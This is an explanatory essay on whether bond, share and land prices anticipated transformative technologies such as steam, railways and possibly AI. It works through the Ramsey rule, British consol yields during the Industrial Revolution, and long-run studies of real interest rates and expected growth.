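# The track record of financial markets in anticipating transformative technologies

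## How an asset price can contain a forecast of technology

A financial asset is a claim on future payments, so its price today depends on what investors expect to happen before those payments arrive. If enough investors expect a new technology to change the economy, bond and share prices should show some trace of that expectation. Economists and historians have looked for such traces around *transformative technologies*, which change how fast an economy grows or how most of it works. Many of their cases involve a *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads across most industries and prompts further inventions. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, lists steam, electricity and computing, and counts AI as a likely addition. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using long-term interest rates to forecast transformative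 AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

Railways, electricity and the internet all changed the economies that adopted them, yet each time shares in the companies building them collapsed along the way. Long-term interest rates, which standard theory ties to expected growth, also showed little obvious sign of these changes in advance. *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2024) examines seven centuries of these rates and finds a persistent decline since the Renaissance. The breaks that appear consistently in the data fall at the Black Death and the government defaults of 1557, both well before the steam engine.

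Blaming investors for this requires knowing how a correct forecast would have affected prices, which is less obvious than it sounds.

### From profits to share prices

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts. A pound of profit due in ten years is worth less than a pound today, because the buyer could have lent the money out in the meantime and because the profit may never come. Investors therefore discount it:

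P = D₁/(1+k) + D₂/(1+k)² + D₃/(1+k)³ + …

P is today's price, D₁ is the profit that investors expect the company to pay out after one year, D₂ after two, and so on. The discount rate k is the safe interest rate plus an extra return for risk. The extra return is mostly for *systematic risk*, which hits the whole economy at once, so holding many different shares does not remove it. *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, derives the formula from the assumption that nobody can make a riskless profit out of nothing, provided that the price contains no bubble.

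Take a young company and a discount rate of 10%:

- Year 1: expected profit £0, worth £0 today.
- Year 2: expected profit £50, worth £41.32 today.
- Year 3: expected profit £100, worth £75.13 today, after which the company closes.

The share is worth £116.45. If investors learn that a rival will cut the third year's profit to £60, the price falls at once to £86.40, a loss of 26% before the company has earned anything. If they learn instead that the technology will work as hoped but all the profits will arrive a year late, the price drops to about £106. It would also drop to about £106 if the profits were on time but the final one were £86, so the price alone does not show whether investors expect a delay or a slightly lower profit.

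Nor does the formula contain the technology's value to society. It contains profits, and competition can hand most of the gains to customers.

### From growth to interest rates

Investors can value a safe bond without guessing at profits because its payments are fixed. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, study government bonds for this reason. When the price of a safe bond changes, investors must have changed how they value future money, whereas a share price can also move because they have changed their view of the company's payments.

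The link from growth to the safe rate is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the *real interest rate*, the interest rate minus inflation. Impatience, ρ, is the return people would want for waiting even if they expected to be no richer later. g is the expected growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption over time. With ρ = 1%, σ = 1 and growth of 2%, r is 3%. If people come to expect growth of 4%, r rises to 5%.

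The logic of the rule is that people who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Every loan needs a lender, so the interest rate rises until saving looks worthwhile again. When σ is low, people strongly dislike being poor now and rich later, so the rate must rise more to discourage borrowing. At σ = 0.5, the same news about growth would raise r from 5% to 9%.

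This rule assumes that people know what growth will be. Chow and colleagues also give a version for uncertain growth, which subtracts the variance of growth divided by 2σ². With σ = 1, this lowers the interest rate by only 0.02 percentage points if the standard deviation of growth is two points, but by two points if it is twenty. A technology that might bring either great wealth or disaster could therefore raise expected growth and leave interest rates unchanged. Chow and colleagues also note that rates need not rise if people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', or if new goods keep extra spending as valuable to the rich as it was when they were poor.

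One advantage of bonds over shares is that their yields help show when investors expect growth to pick up. A ten-year bond's yield reflects expected growth over the next ten years and a thirty-year bond's yield reflects it over the next thirty, so the gap between them gives some indication of the expected timing.

### Good news for growth can be bad news for shares

Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the rate that discounts them, so the price can rise or fall. If profits grow at the rate g forever, the sum above simplifies to P = D₁/(k − g). If we ignore risk and substitute the Ramsey rule for k, the denominator becomes ρ + g/σ − g. The table shows the price of a share in the whole economy that is about to yield £1, with ρ at 1%, when expected growth doubles from 1% to 2%.

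| σ | Price at 1% growth | Price at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £50 | £33 |
| 1 | £100 | £100 |
| 1.25 | £125 | £167 |

The same news about technology cuts the price by a third, leaves it unchanged or raises it by a third, depending on σ, which nobody can observe directly. *Risks for the Long Run* (Bansal and Yaron, 2004) derives the same dividing line at σ = 1 in a fuller model that includes risk. Chow and colleagues print the condition reversed, but their own example, in which σ = 0.1 implies sharply lower share prices, fits the version here. Economists have not agreed on a value for σ. Macroeconomists often set it below 1 and finance economists often set it above 1; Bansal and Yaron use 1.5.

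The value of σ above which good news raises prices also depends on the asset. In Bansal and Yaron's model, if company payouts respond three times as strongly to growth news as consumption does, σ need only exceed one third for good news to raise share prices. A new industry's profits may multiply from almost nothing while the discount rate rises by a percentage point or two. Its shares should therefore rise on good news about its technology even in an economy where the market as a whole falls because older industries face the higher discount rate without the new profits. Comparing railway shares with other shares is thus more informative than looking at the level of either, since much of the change in the discount rate affects both and cancels out.

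### Four ways to be right

Whether a market anticipated a technology involves several questions. A market can do well on one and poorly on another, so it helps to judge each kind of price by four criteria.

*Direction* is the easiest test to pass. Prices had to move the way a correct forecast would have moved them. Interest rates, for example, had to rise before a *growth acceleration* (a lasting rise in an economy's growth rate).

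*Size* compares the price movement with the growth or profits that followed. Investors who rightly expect a railway to be profitable, but bid for its shares as if it would earn three times what it does, are right about direction but badly wrong about size.

*Timing* is when the effects arrive, and the later they arrive, the less they add to today's price. Kishtainy reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam brought its gains only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy. An investor who foresaw this in 1790 would have been valuing gains forty years away. At a discount rate of 5%, £100 due in forty years is worth £14, so even perfect foresight would have had little effect on a share price.

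Only the prices of individual companies' shares and bonds can show whether investors picked the *winning companies*, because interest rates carry no information about one firm relative to another.

### Prices that prove wrong

The *efficient market hypothesis* is the claim that prices reflect available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market by using it. Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, calls the strict version "surely false", because gathering information and trading on it cost money. He considers a weaker version more sensible, in which prices reflect information until acting on more of it would cost as much as it earned.

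Asset prices can contain forecasts because investors try to profit from what they expect to happen. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2013* (2013) explains that if investors could predict that a share would rise a lot over the next year, they would buy it immediately and drive the price up now. In an essay that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe a case that the economist Armen Alchian noticed in 1954. After the public announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, while shares in producers of other nuclear metals stayed flat. The government had released nothing about lithium. Alchian, who worked at the RAND research institute, wrote a paper naming lithium as the material in the bomb, and RAND's leadership suppressed it.

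In the bomb example, investors got both the direction and the winners right, but the bomb already existed and some people knew what was in it. Forecasting what a technology will do to the economy decades later is a different task, and there may be nobody doing it. One reader of Chow and colleagues' essay objected that prices only combine what traders have thought about, so a possibility that none of them has considered does not affect prices. Another pointed out that Jane Street, a large trading firm, does not put its own money into bets on interest rates that may take years to pay off.

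Even an efficient price will usually differ from what the asset turns out to be worth. Suppose a company has a one-in-five chance of earning its owners £1,000 and will otherwise earn nothing. Leaving discounting aside, £200 is the right price, although the company will end up worth either £1,000 or nothing. Four times out of five, its value will fall from £200 to nothing, and a historian will suspect that its buyers were foolish. Chow and colleagues write that the current price is "almost certainly wrong" but is still the best guess. To show that investors had made a mistake, we would need enough such companies to see whether far more than four in five failed. For whole technologies, there are only about five episodes to study, and the companies within each tended to rise and fall together.

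The economist Robert Shiller, however, found that share prices move too much in the short run and that the market as a whole is fairly predictable over several years, tending to fall after prices have been high relative to earnings. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honoured him for this work in 2013, in the same prize it gave to Fama.

### Testing two things at once

Shiller's finding is not conclusive because of what Fama calls the *joint hypothesis problem*. To show that a price was wrong, a researcher has to compare it with a model of the right price, and if the two differ, either the market or the model may be wrong. Fama concludes that irrational bubbles are indistinguishable from rational changes in the return that investors require. It is therefore safer to call a large rise and fall in prices a *boom and bust*, and to use *bubble* only for the claim that prices exceeded any reasonable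 estimate of value.

The problem is severe for interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, who models an economy in which investors differ from one another and AI automates most human labour. In the model, growth jumps from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The Ramsey rule with ρ = 1% and σ = 1 would put that rate at 12%. So two economists could agree about what investors expected and still disagree about whether a flat interest rate was a mistake.

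The four counts depend on the model to different degrees. A judgment about size depends on it entirely, while a judgment about winning companies needs far less theory because it compares firms that face much the same interest rate. Fama puts most trust in *event studies*, which measure how prices react in the days around a piece of news, too short a time for the required return to change much. They work well for a surprise announcement but poorly for a technology that spreads through the economy over half a century.

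### The episodes and their prices

| Episode | Prices that existed |
|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution in Britain, about 1760 to 1850 | Consols, which are British government bonds that pay a fixed sum for ever and have no repayment date; hardly any shares in manufacturers |
| Canals and railways in Britain, 1790 to 1850 | Canal shares; railway shares, many of them partly paid (bought with a deposit, with further instalments due when the company demanded them); consols |
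| Canals and railroads in the United States, from the 1810s | State bonds that financed canals; railroad bonds and shares |
| Electricity, cars and radio, 1880 to 1932 | Shares in single companies and whole industries; stock market indices; ordinary bonds |
| Internet and telecoms, 1995 to 2002 | All of these types except canal securities, plus inflation-linked bonds |

*Inflation-linked bonds* make payments that rise with prices, so their yields measure real interest rates directly. The United States has issued them only since 1997, and the British yields that Chow and colleagues use begin in 1985. For earlier episodes, researchers have to start with an ordinary bond yield and subtract either an estimate of the inflation investors expected or the inflation that actually occurred, which investors could not have known. Estimates of expected inflation are rough even for recent years. Chow and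 colleagues point out that in September 2023, a mechanical forecast based on past American inflation would have given 3.7% for the year ahead, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point is as large as the entire rise in the real interest rate that the Ramsey rule would predict, at σ = 1, if investors foresaw growth rising from 1% to 2% a year.

Consols never mature, so their yield combines expectations about next year with expectations about the next century. Researchers therefore can't use them to compare ten-year and thirty-year yields, which might show when investors expected growth to accelerate.

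## British interest rates during the Industrial Revolution

Parliament created consols in 1751 by merging several older debts. Investors traded them throughout the Industrial Revolution, so their prices are an obvious place to look for signs that investors anticipated it. A consol with a face value of £100 paid £3 a year, so a buyer who paid £60 for one earned a yield of 5%. If investors expected faster growth, the Ramsey rule implies that yields should have risen as it approached and stayed higher while it lasted.

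Yields rose for half a century. Clark's *Debt, Deficits, and Crowding Out* gives five-year averages of 2.93% in the early 1750s and 5.25% in the late 1790s. Yields then fell for forty years while growth was speeding up.

| Years | Major war | Consol yield (%) | Military spending (% of GDP) | Return on land (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750–54 | | 2.93 | 2.5 | 3.84 |
| 1760–64 | Seven Years' War | 3.79 | 11.0 | 3.90 |
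| 1770–74 | | 3.48 | 3.0 | 3.03 |
| 1780–84 | American independence | 5.11 | 9.8 | 3.77 |
| 1785–89 | | 4.18 | 3.1 | 4.23 |
| 1795–99 | Revolutionary France | 5.25 | 11.9 | 3.71 |
| 1810–14 | Napoleon | 4.81 | 15.2 | 3.34 |
| 1820–24 | | 3.88 | 4.1 | 3.30 |
| 1830–34 | | 3.51 | 3.2 | 3.72 |
| 1835–39 | | 3.29 | 2.8 | 2.82 |

Consols yielded 3.5% in both the early 1770s and the early 1830s, although Watt's steam engine, the cotton mills and the Liverpool and Manchester Railway had all arrived in between. Britain was at peace in both periods.

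Much of the fall in consol yields after Waterloo came quickly. Fisher, in *The theory of interest*, puts the yield at 4.41% in 1820 and 3.30% in 1824, though it rose back to 3.79% in 1826 after a banking crisis. Brown, Burdekin and Weidenmier (2005), in *Volatility in an Era of Reduced Uncertainty*, find that the price of consols never dropped below £80 between April 1831 and 1910. The yield therefore stayed at or under 3.75%, even when the price dipped from 1846 to 1850, the years of the Irish famine and the 1848 revolution in France. The yield could not go far below 3%, because the government had the right to redeem consols at £100.

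### War news and consol prices

Brown and colleagues also list the ten largest monthly rises and the ten largest monthly falls in consol prices between 1729 and 1959, and connect none of them with an invention or an industry. Nine of the rises came between 1748 and 1814, and seven of the falls between 1778 and 1815. Prices fell in March 1778, when France joined the American side, and again in March 1815, when Napoleon retook Paris. They rose in 1761 and 1762 as Britain captured French territory, and in January 1814 as Napoleon's first defeat approached. A few of the moves had financial causes, such as the first collection of a new income tax in 1799.

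This doesn't rule out foresight, since expectations of growth would probably have entered prices gradually over years, but it does show that prices also reflected other things. After 1815 volatility fell by more than half, but politics still affected yields. *How Did Britain Democratize?* (Dasgupta and Ziblatt, 2015) finds that perceived political risk rose before the 1832 Reform Act, which widened the vote, and that yields fell after both reform and repression.

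Clark measures the effect of war with a regression on 23 five-year averages from 1727 to 1839:

consol yield = 3.03 + 0.04 × debt sales + 0.12 × military spending

Debt sales are the government's net receipts from borrowing, and both debt sales and military spending are measured as percentages of GDP. The equation accounts for 62% of the variation in yields. An increase in military spending of 10% of GDP adds about 1.2 percentage points to the yield, although the standard error implies a range of roughly 0.2 to 2.2. The estimated effect of debt sales is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Governments sold debt mostly to pay for wars, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

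One reason war could have raised yields is that investors feared the government would default. Clark's evidence for this comes from landowners who owed the Crown a fixed yearly payment and could buy out the obligation. Doing so was equivalent to buying a riskless perpetual bond. Between 1794 and 1815, landowners who did this accepted a return averaging 0.67 percentage points less than the after-tax yield on consols. The gap had disappeared by the 1820s.

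The other reason follows from the Ramsey rule. A war makes people temporarily poorer, and they expect their consumption to grow again once it ends. High wartime yields may therefore reflect expected growth, but only from the recovery that follows a war.

These yields are nominal, which matters little for most of the period because Britain was on the gold standard and investors had no reason to expect lasting inflation. The exception began in 1797, when the Bank of England stopped exchanging its notes for gold. Prices rose, and the economic historians Carol Heim and Philip Mirowski calculated that real yields during the wars with revolutionary France were lower than in peacetime. But they used realised inflation. Temin and Voth (2005) point out in *Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution* that investors at the time rightly expected prices to fall again, so the expected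 real rate was probably high.

### How far faster growth should have moved yields

Growth accelerated less during the Industrial Revolution than the word "revolution" suggests. Economists usually measure the acceleration by productivity growth, the growth in output not explained by extra workers, machines and land. In 1981 Charles Feinstein estimated that productivity growth rose from 0.2% a year before 1800 to 1.3% in the following three decades. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley later cut this estimate sharply, because they found that earlier work had given too much weight to cotton, which was growing very fast but was a small part of the economy.

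Two later studies reach similar answers using different methods. Antràs and Voth (2003), in *Factor prices and productivity growth during the British industrial revolution*, estimate productivity growth from wages, land rents and the return on capital. If all three can rise in real terms, the economy must be producing more from the same inputs. They use consol yields as their interest rate, so their estimate isn't fully independent of the series discussed here. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use wages and population. In a farming economy, population growth normally lowers wages, so when wages and population both rise, productivity has probably improved. They find that productivity grew 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

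| Estimate | Productivity growth before about 1800 (% a year) | After (% a year) | Implied rise in the real interest rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Crafts and Harley | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Antràs and Voth | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Bouscasse and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The last column applies the Ramsey rule with σ = 1 and assumes that growth in consumption per person rose by as much as productivity growth did. On the three more recent estimates, investors with perfect foresight should have raised the interest rate by about 0.3 percentage points. That would raise a consol's yield from 3.5% to 3.8% and lower its price from £86 to £79. An increase in military spending of 10% of GDP would lower the price of the same consol to £64.

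Foreseeing the acceleration decades ahead would have raised yields even less. Suppose an investor in 1770 knew that growth would accelerate in 1810. The higher discount rate would apply only to payments after 1810, which make up a quarter of the consol's value when discounted at 3.5%. The yield should then have risen by 0.07 percentage points.

Clark's equation is far too imprecise to detect an effect this small. Putting his own figures back into it gives a typical error of about 0.4 points in any five-year period, which is larger than the effect itself. Yields were above the equation's value in every five-year period from 1775 to 1809, by an average of 0.4 points. This could be read as foresight, but the excess had nearly vanished by the late 1820s, when growth was faster and would continue for decades. The equation also overshoots by 0.6 points between 1740 and 1764, so long runs of errors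 in one direction seem to be normal for it.

Flat yields are therefore poor evidence that investors failed to foresee faster growth. They would be better evidence if Feinstein had been right, because a lasting rise of 1.1 points should have been visible in the peaceful 1830s. With σ = 0.5, the expected rise doubles to 0.6 points, which might just be detectable, but the disappearing default premium was lowering yields at the same time, as was whatever had been reducing real interest rates since the Renaissance.

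### Land, houses and private loans

If consols mostly reflect war and the government's credit, returns on private assets might be a better guide to whether investors expected faster growth. From 1818 to 1840, a commission investigated the property of charities throughout England and Wales. Its reports list the prices charities paid for land and houses, the rent they collected and the interest they earned on loans. Clark used these records to calculate rates of return from 1725 to 1839. The charities' returns seem representative, since their mortgages earned 4.54% on average from the 1740s to the 1790s, the same as the Sun Fire insurance company's mortgages.

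The return on land averaged 3.9% between 1750 and 1764 and 3.3% between 1800 and 1824. Houses returned about 5% before repairs, which cost roughly two percentage points. Clark also reports returns on rent charges, which were perpetual fixed payments secured on a property. None of these returns rose when the government borrowed heavily.

Returns on land didn't rise in anticipation of growth either, although they are an awkward test. Clark measures the return as rent divided by price, and a buyer who expects rents to grow will accept a lower return today. Some of the fall in land returns could therefore reflect expected rent growth, but not much, because real farm rents grew by only about 0.45% a year from 1760 to 1814. Each five-year estimate also has a margin of error of at least 0.25 percentage points either way, so an effect of 0.3 points could go undetected in land returns as easily as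 in consol yields.

The law capped interest on private bonds and mortgages at 5%, so Clark estimated what the average rate would have been without the cap by assuming that rates followed a bell curve whose upper end the law had cut off. His estimates average 4.4% between 1765 and 1779 and 5.0% between 1820 and 1839. This is the only series that rises as a forecast of faster growth would predict, and the rise is larger than such a forecast would require. It is weak evidence, though, because it depends on a few dozen loans in each period and on the bell-curve assumption, and the same method gives 5.6% for the late 1720s, when no acceleration in growth was in prospect.

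### The 5% ceiling

The cap may explain why interest rates seem so uninformative. Parliament lowered the maximum rate on private loans from 6% to 5% in 1714, and a lender who charged more risked a fine of three times the sum lent, according to Temin and Voth's *Private borrowing during the financial revolution*. Consols and rent charges were exempt. When money became scarce, a bank already charging 5% could not raise its rate, so it had to turn borrowers away, and the quoted rate would stay at 5% however desperate they were.

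Temin and Voth found this happening at Hoare's, a private bank in the West End of London whose balance sheets survive from 1702. In the early eighteenth century, the bank made 92% of its interest-bearing loans at the legal maximum rate. During the Seven Years' War, it told a would-be borrower, "At present we do not advance Money to anyone on any security". Its depositors were moving their money into government debt, so it was calling in loans to pay them. Over the whole period to 1862, the bank lent about 9% less in wartime than in peacetime, relative to trend. Lending was roughly 15% lower for each extra percentage point on the consol yield.

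Hoare's may not have been typical, since it was a single bank with rich customers and was close to the market for government debt. The ceiling also did not always bind. In 1774, when consols yielded 3.48%, the bank lent at 4%, 4.5% and 5%. Clark adds that lenders could have avoided the ceiling by buying houses and land themselves. A severe shortage of capital should then have raised returns on property, but he finds no such rise.

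The ceiling matters for the question of foresight because it kept the people with the best information from bidding up interest rates. A mill owner who expected to earn 20% on new spinning machines could not legally offer 10% for a loan to buy them. Adam Smith approved of this restriction because he thought a higher limit would send the country's savings to "prodigals and projectors" (projectors were people who promoted new ventures).

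### Did war borrowing starve industry?

The economic historian Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1984 that British growth was slow because government borrowing crowded out private investment. In his model, each pound the government borrowed displaced a pound of private investment, and Britain could have grown twice as fast without the French wars. If he was right, an investor in 1790 could have judged the new technology correctly and still have overestimated growth by failing to foresee the wars.

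Clark's evidence is hard to reconcile with displacement on that scale. If builders had been short of capital, house rents should have risen faster than building costs, but between 1780 and 1815 they rose slightly more slowly. Brick output kept pace with GDP from 1785 to 1840. However, the government borrowed almost 15% of GDP in 1796, and that money had to come from someone's savings.

Larry Neal suggested that foreigners supplied much of the money, but they held only 2% of the long-term debt by 1815, down from around 15% in the third quarter of the eighteenth century. Robert Barro proposed that people saved more because they foresaw the taxes that would repay the debt. Clark doubts that they could have worked out how much to save. He cites a 420-page history of the national debt, published in 1810, that never compares the debt with national income.

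His own tentative answer is that land became less important to the economy. Rents from land and houses fell from about 27% of GDP in the early eighteenth century to 18% in the 1830s, so people who wanted a steady income had to find it elsewhere, and many bought government debt. That demand would have held yields down regardless of what investors thought of steam or cotton.

Temin and Voth take an intermediate position, based on the records of Hoare's Bank. When government debt rose 1% above its trend, the bank's lending fell 0.2% to 0.34% below its own trend, with larger effects over several years. In years when the bank's lending was below trend, industrial output was about 9% lower in wartime than in peacetime. In other years, output was almost the same in war and peace. These results are consistent with credit scarcity doing real damage without raising the interest rates that banks charged.

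### Mills without shares

All this evidence comes from government debt, property and ordinary loans, and hardly any of it shows how investors valued the industries that were changing the economy. Cotton mills, ironworks and engine makers such as Boulton and Watt were partnerships, and outsiders could not buy into them on a stock exchange. Ventura and Voth's *Debt into Growth* describes owners who expanded by reinvesting their profits and borrowed, if at all, from family, friends and neighbours. The law kept English banks small by limiting them to six partners. Until the mid-1820s, a company also generally needed Parliament's permission to issue tradable shares, which canal companies obtained but most manufacturers did not seek.

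As a result, industry earned far more on capital than savers could. Ventura and Voth report that the return on capital in Britain rose from 10% in 1770 to over 23% in 1860, while the consol yield fell from about 3.5% to 3.2%. In a well-connected market, savers would have sold consols and financed mills until the difference in returns was no more than fair compensation for risk. Instead, the gains from new technology went to existing mill owners as profits, which had little influence on the price of government debt.

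Ventura and Voth even argue that government debt sped up industrialisation. The nobility, who held most of the country's wealth, had been investing it in low-return improvements to their estates. When they bought government bonds instead, they hired fewer workers, which kept wages low and left mill owners more profit to reinvest. On this account, the consol yield reflected what landowners could earn from improvements such as draining fields, and cotton spinners' prospects did not affect it.

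Economic historians disagree about how closely the market for government debt was tied to private lending. Antràs and Voth treat consols as the benchmark for other long-term lending, and they cite a correlation of 0.82 between consol yields and the interest that charities earned. That correlation is calculated from five data points, each an average over a decade. Temin and Voth (the same Voth) studied individual loans at Hoare's bank and found no relation between the bank's rates and the yield on government debt, at least before 1725. They criticise using one to stand in for the other. Monnet (2019), in *Interest Rates*, reports that economic historians have also reached no consensus on whether growth theory can explain the returns on financial assets.

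### What economists expected

Even a perfect market could only have combined people's forecasts, and the leading economists of the time did not predict sustained acceleration. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a country could eventually acquire all the wealth that its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would be low. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would tend to outrun the food supply. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say toured England in 1814 and was impressed to find steam engines weaving cotton, brewing beer and churning butter, but he expected heavy taxes and debt to make British goods uncompetitive once Europe had recovered from the war.

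David Ricardo, who made his fortune dealing in government debt, argued in his *Principles* of 1817 that profits tend to fall as a growing population has to farm poorer land, although better machinery and farming could delay this. An investor who believed only that profits would fall had good reason to buy consols after Waterloo, because falling profits should lower interest rates and so raise the price of consols. That investor would have done very well despite being wrong about growth, as the price rose from about £69 in the late 1810s to £91 in the late 1830s. Someone who foresaw faster growth and sold consols, expecting interest rates to rise, would have lost money.

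## Real interest rates and faster growth across countries and centuries

British yields fell while growth was speeding up, but one acceleration in one country cannot show whether interest rates usually rise ahead of growth. Researchers have compared the two in many other places and periods, and their comparisons answer different questions:

- Comparing interest rates with the growth that followed shows whether rates would have made a useful forecast. If they would not, either investors failed to foresee growth or growth does not move rates.
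- Comparing interest rates with surveys of expected growth shows whether expectations move rates, even when the expectations turn out to be wrong.
- Looking at interest rates around a known growth acceleration comes closest to asking whether markets foresaw a transformative technology, but there are very few cases.

### Seven centuries of falling rates

The economic historian Paul Schmelzing assembled the longest record of real interest rates and analyses it with Kenneth Rogoff and Barbara Rossi. The record runs from 1311 to 2022 and covers Italy, Britain, the Netherlands, France, Germany, Spain, the United States and Japan. The rates come from voluntary loans to governments with an average maturity of a little over ten years. Schmelzing excluded 339 forced loans, many of which paid no interest.

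Rogoff and colleagues find that the average real interest rate, weighted by each country's GDP, fell by about 1.7 percentage points a century. When rates moved away from this trend, they usually closed half the gap within one to three years. Faster growth brought no lasting rise in real rates, and for most of the period they moved in the opposite direction to growth in output and population.

The size of this trend makes it hard to interpret, even though it looks like strong evidence against the Ramsey rule. A fall of 1.7 points a century adds up to about 12 points over seven centuries. If growth per person had risen from zero to 2% a year over the same period, the rule with σ = 1 would have raised the interest rate by only two points. Other factors would then have lowered rates by about 14 points, seven times as much as growth raised them. Rogoff and colleagues suggest that government bonds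 became easier to sell, default became less likely, or growing wealth made people more patient.

They also looked for *structural breaks*, dates when the behaviour of interest rates changed abruptly. One method, which searches the whole record without being given any dates, finds no breaks in seven of the eleven series tested, including both global averages. One British series has a break in 1814, but that was the year of Napoleon's first defeat, and another British series, which starts in 1703, has none.

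Their other method tests for breaks only at dates they picked beforehand (1349, 1557, 1694, 1914 and 1981), so it could not have found one at industrialisation. The two methods agree best on the Black Death and the defaults of 1557.

Growth accelerated gradually, and neither method is good at detecting gradual change. The search for breaks at unknown dates first removes a straight-line trend from the data, which would also remove part of any slow rise in rates. The lack of a break at industrialisation is therefore about as uninformative as the flat consol yields. An earlier version of the paper, *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates 1311-2021* (Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, 2022), adds that earlier long spells of unusually low rates were mostly times of relative geopolitical calm, which fits the effect of war on consols.

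The inflation estimates introduce more noise. Rogoff and colleagues estimate expected inflation as a weighted average of inflation over the previous seven years, with a weight of 33% on the latest year and less on each earlier one. If a bad harvest raises prices by 12%, this method subtracts about four percentage points from the following year's real rate, even though lenders probably expected prices to fall back after the next good harvest. Such errors could easily hide a response to growth news, but they cannot explain a decline lasting seven centuries because each one fades within a few years.

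### Why modern studies also find weak links

More recent data don't show a clear relationship between growth and real rates either. Andrews and Farboodi list several studies that find a modest or negative link, including James Hamilton and colleagues' *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (2016), Claudio Borio and colleagues' *Why So Low for So Long?* (2017) and Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West's *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates* (2019). According to Rogoff and colleagues, the only systematic relationship Hamilton's team found was between American real rates and those in the rest of the world. Lunsford and West found that safe rates from 1890 to 2016 were most strongly associated with demographic factors.

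Andrews and Farboodi point out that these studies use short-term interest rates, rough estimates of expected inflation, or both. Short-term rates are a problem because central banks influence them. When a central bank raises its rate faster than prices and wages can adjust, borrowing becomes more expensive and growth slows. High real rates therefore reduce growth over a few years, even though high expected growth should raise real rates over decades. A study that mixes the two effects could easily find no relationship, even if both are strong.

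Central banks may influence even long-term rates. Nagel (2026), in *Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, finds that real rates in the United States, Germany, Britain and Japan have been higher when people's experience of inflation led them to expect higher inflation. He attributes this to how monetary policy interacts with those expectations. Because people did not foresee that inflation and short-term real rates would later reverse, long-term real rates moved about as much as short-term ones. On this account, real rates can stay high or low for many years without any change in expected growth.

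Growth probably still had some influence. Brookings' *What next for r* estimates that the natural real rate in advanced economies (roughly the rate that would keep inflation stable) fell from over 7% in the early 1980s to between 0% and 1.2% recently. It names low productivity growth as one cause and ageing as another, since people who expect to live longer save more for retirement.

### Do expectations of growth raise interest rates?

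Chow and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed the relationship because they measured real rates badly. They criticise estimates based on past inflation, and they argue that old bond yields include compensation for the risk of default. If that risk declined over the centuries, yields would have fallen even if the safe rate never changed. They suspect that default risk explains the jump in Schmelzing's series during the Napoleonic Wars, and Clark's evidence from landowners' payments to the Crown suggests that they are at least partly right.

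They measure real rates in two ways. One uses the yields of inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries. The other takes ordinary ten-year bonds and subtracts the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the same ten years, using surveys that cover 89 countries and go back about 30 years. The surveys also ask about growth over the next ten years, so Chow and colleagues can estimate

real rate = a + b × expected growth

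where b should equal 1/σ if the Ramsey rule holds. R² in the table is the share of the variation in real rates that expected GDP growth accounts for.

| What they compare | b, linked bonds | R² | b, ordinary bonds | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Changes from one survey to the next | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
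| Changes over five years | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

Every estimate is positive, as the Ramsey rule predicts. In the data from inflation-linked bonds, real rates are 0.6 percentage points higher where forecasters expect GDP to grow one point faster. The average of all the estimates, including those that use expected consumption, is 0.53. That implies σ of about 1.9 and a response roughly half as large as σ = 1 would give. At that rate, if investors had foreseen Britain's 0.3-point acceleration in growth, consol yields would have risen by about 0.16 points.

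The low R² values mean that expected growth explains little of the variation in real rates. In the levels comparison, it explains 21% of the variation among linked bonds and 1% among ordinary ones. Some of the unexplained variation is measurement error, which would also bias b towards zero. The ordinary-bond sample contains many more emerging economies, where inflation and default risk are larger and harder to estimate. But even with linked bonds, anyone inferring expected growth from the level of real rates would often be badly wrong.

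Chow and colleagues' correction for default risk seems to remove more than twice as much from bond yields as it should. They estimate the probability of default from the price of *credit default swaps*, which are contracts that insure a bond against default, and assume that bondholders recover 60% of their money after a default. If the insurance costs 2% a year, the probability of default must be about 5% a year, because only 40% of the money is at stake. They subtract this 5% from the bond's yield, although the expected loss is only 2% a year. This may be why their equation gives a real rate of about −0.9% for a country with 2% expected growth. The correction probably does not account for the positive relationship between expected growth and real rates, since they get the same sign, still statistically significant, when they subtract the insurance cost itself.

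A more serious weakness is that the data contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. The five-year comparison for linked bonds has 183 observations, but the surveys took place twice a year until 2014 and quarterly after that, so successive five-year changes overlap almost entirely. Chow and colleagues adjust their standard errors for the resulting persistence. That adjustment does not account for countries' tendency to move together, as when a global financial crisis lowers growth forecasts and interest rates almost everywhere.

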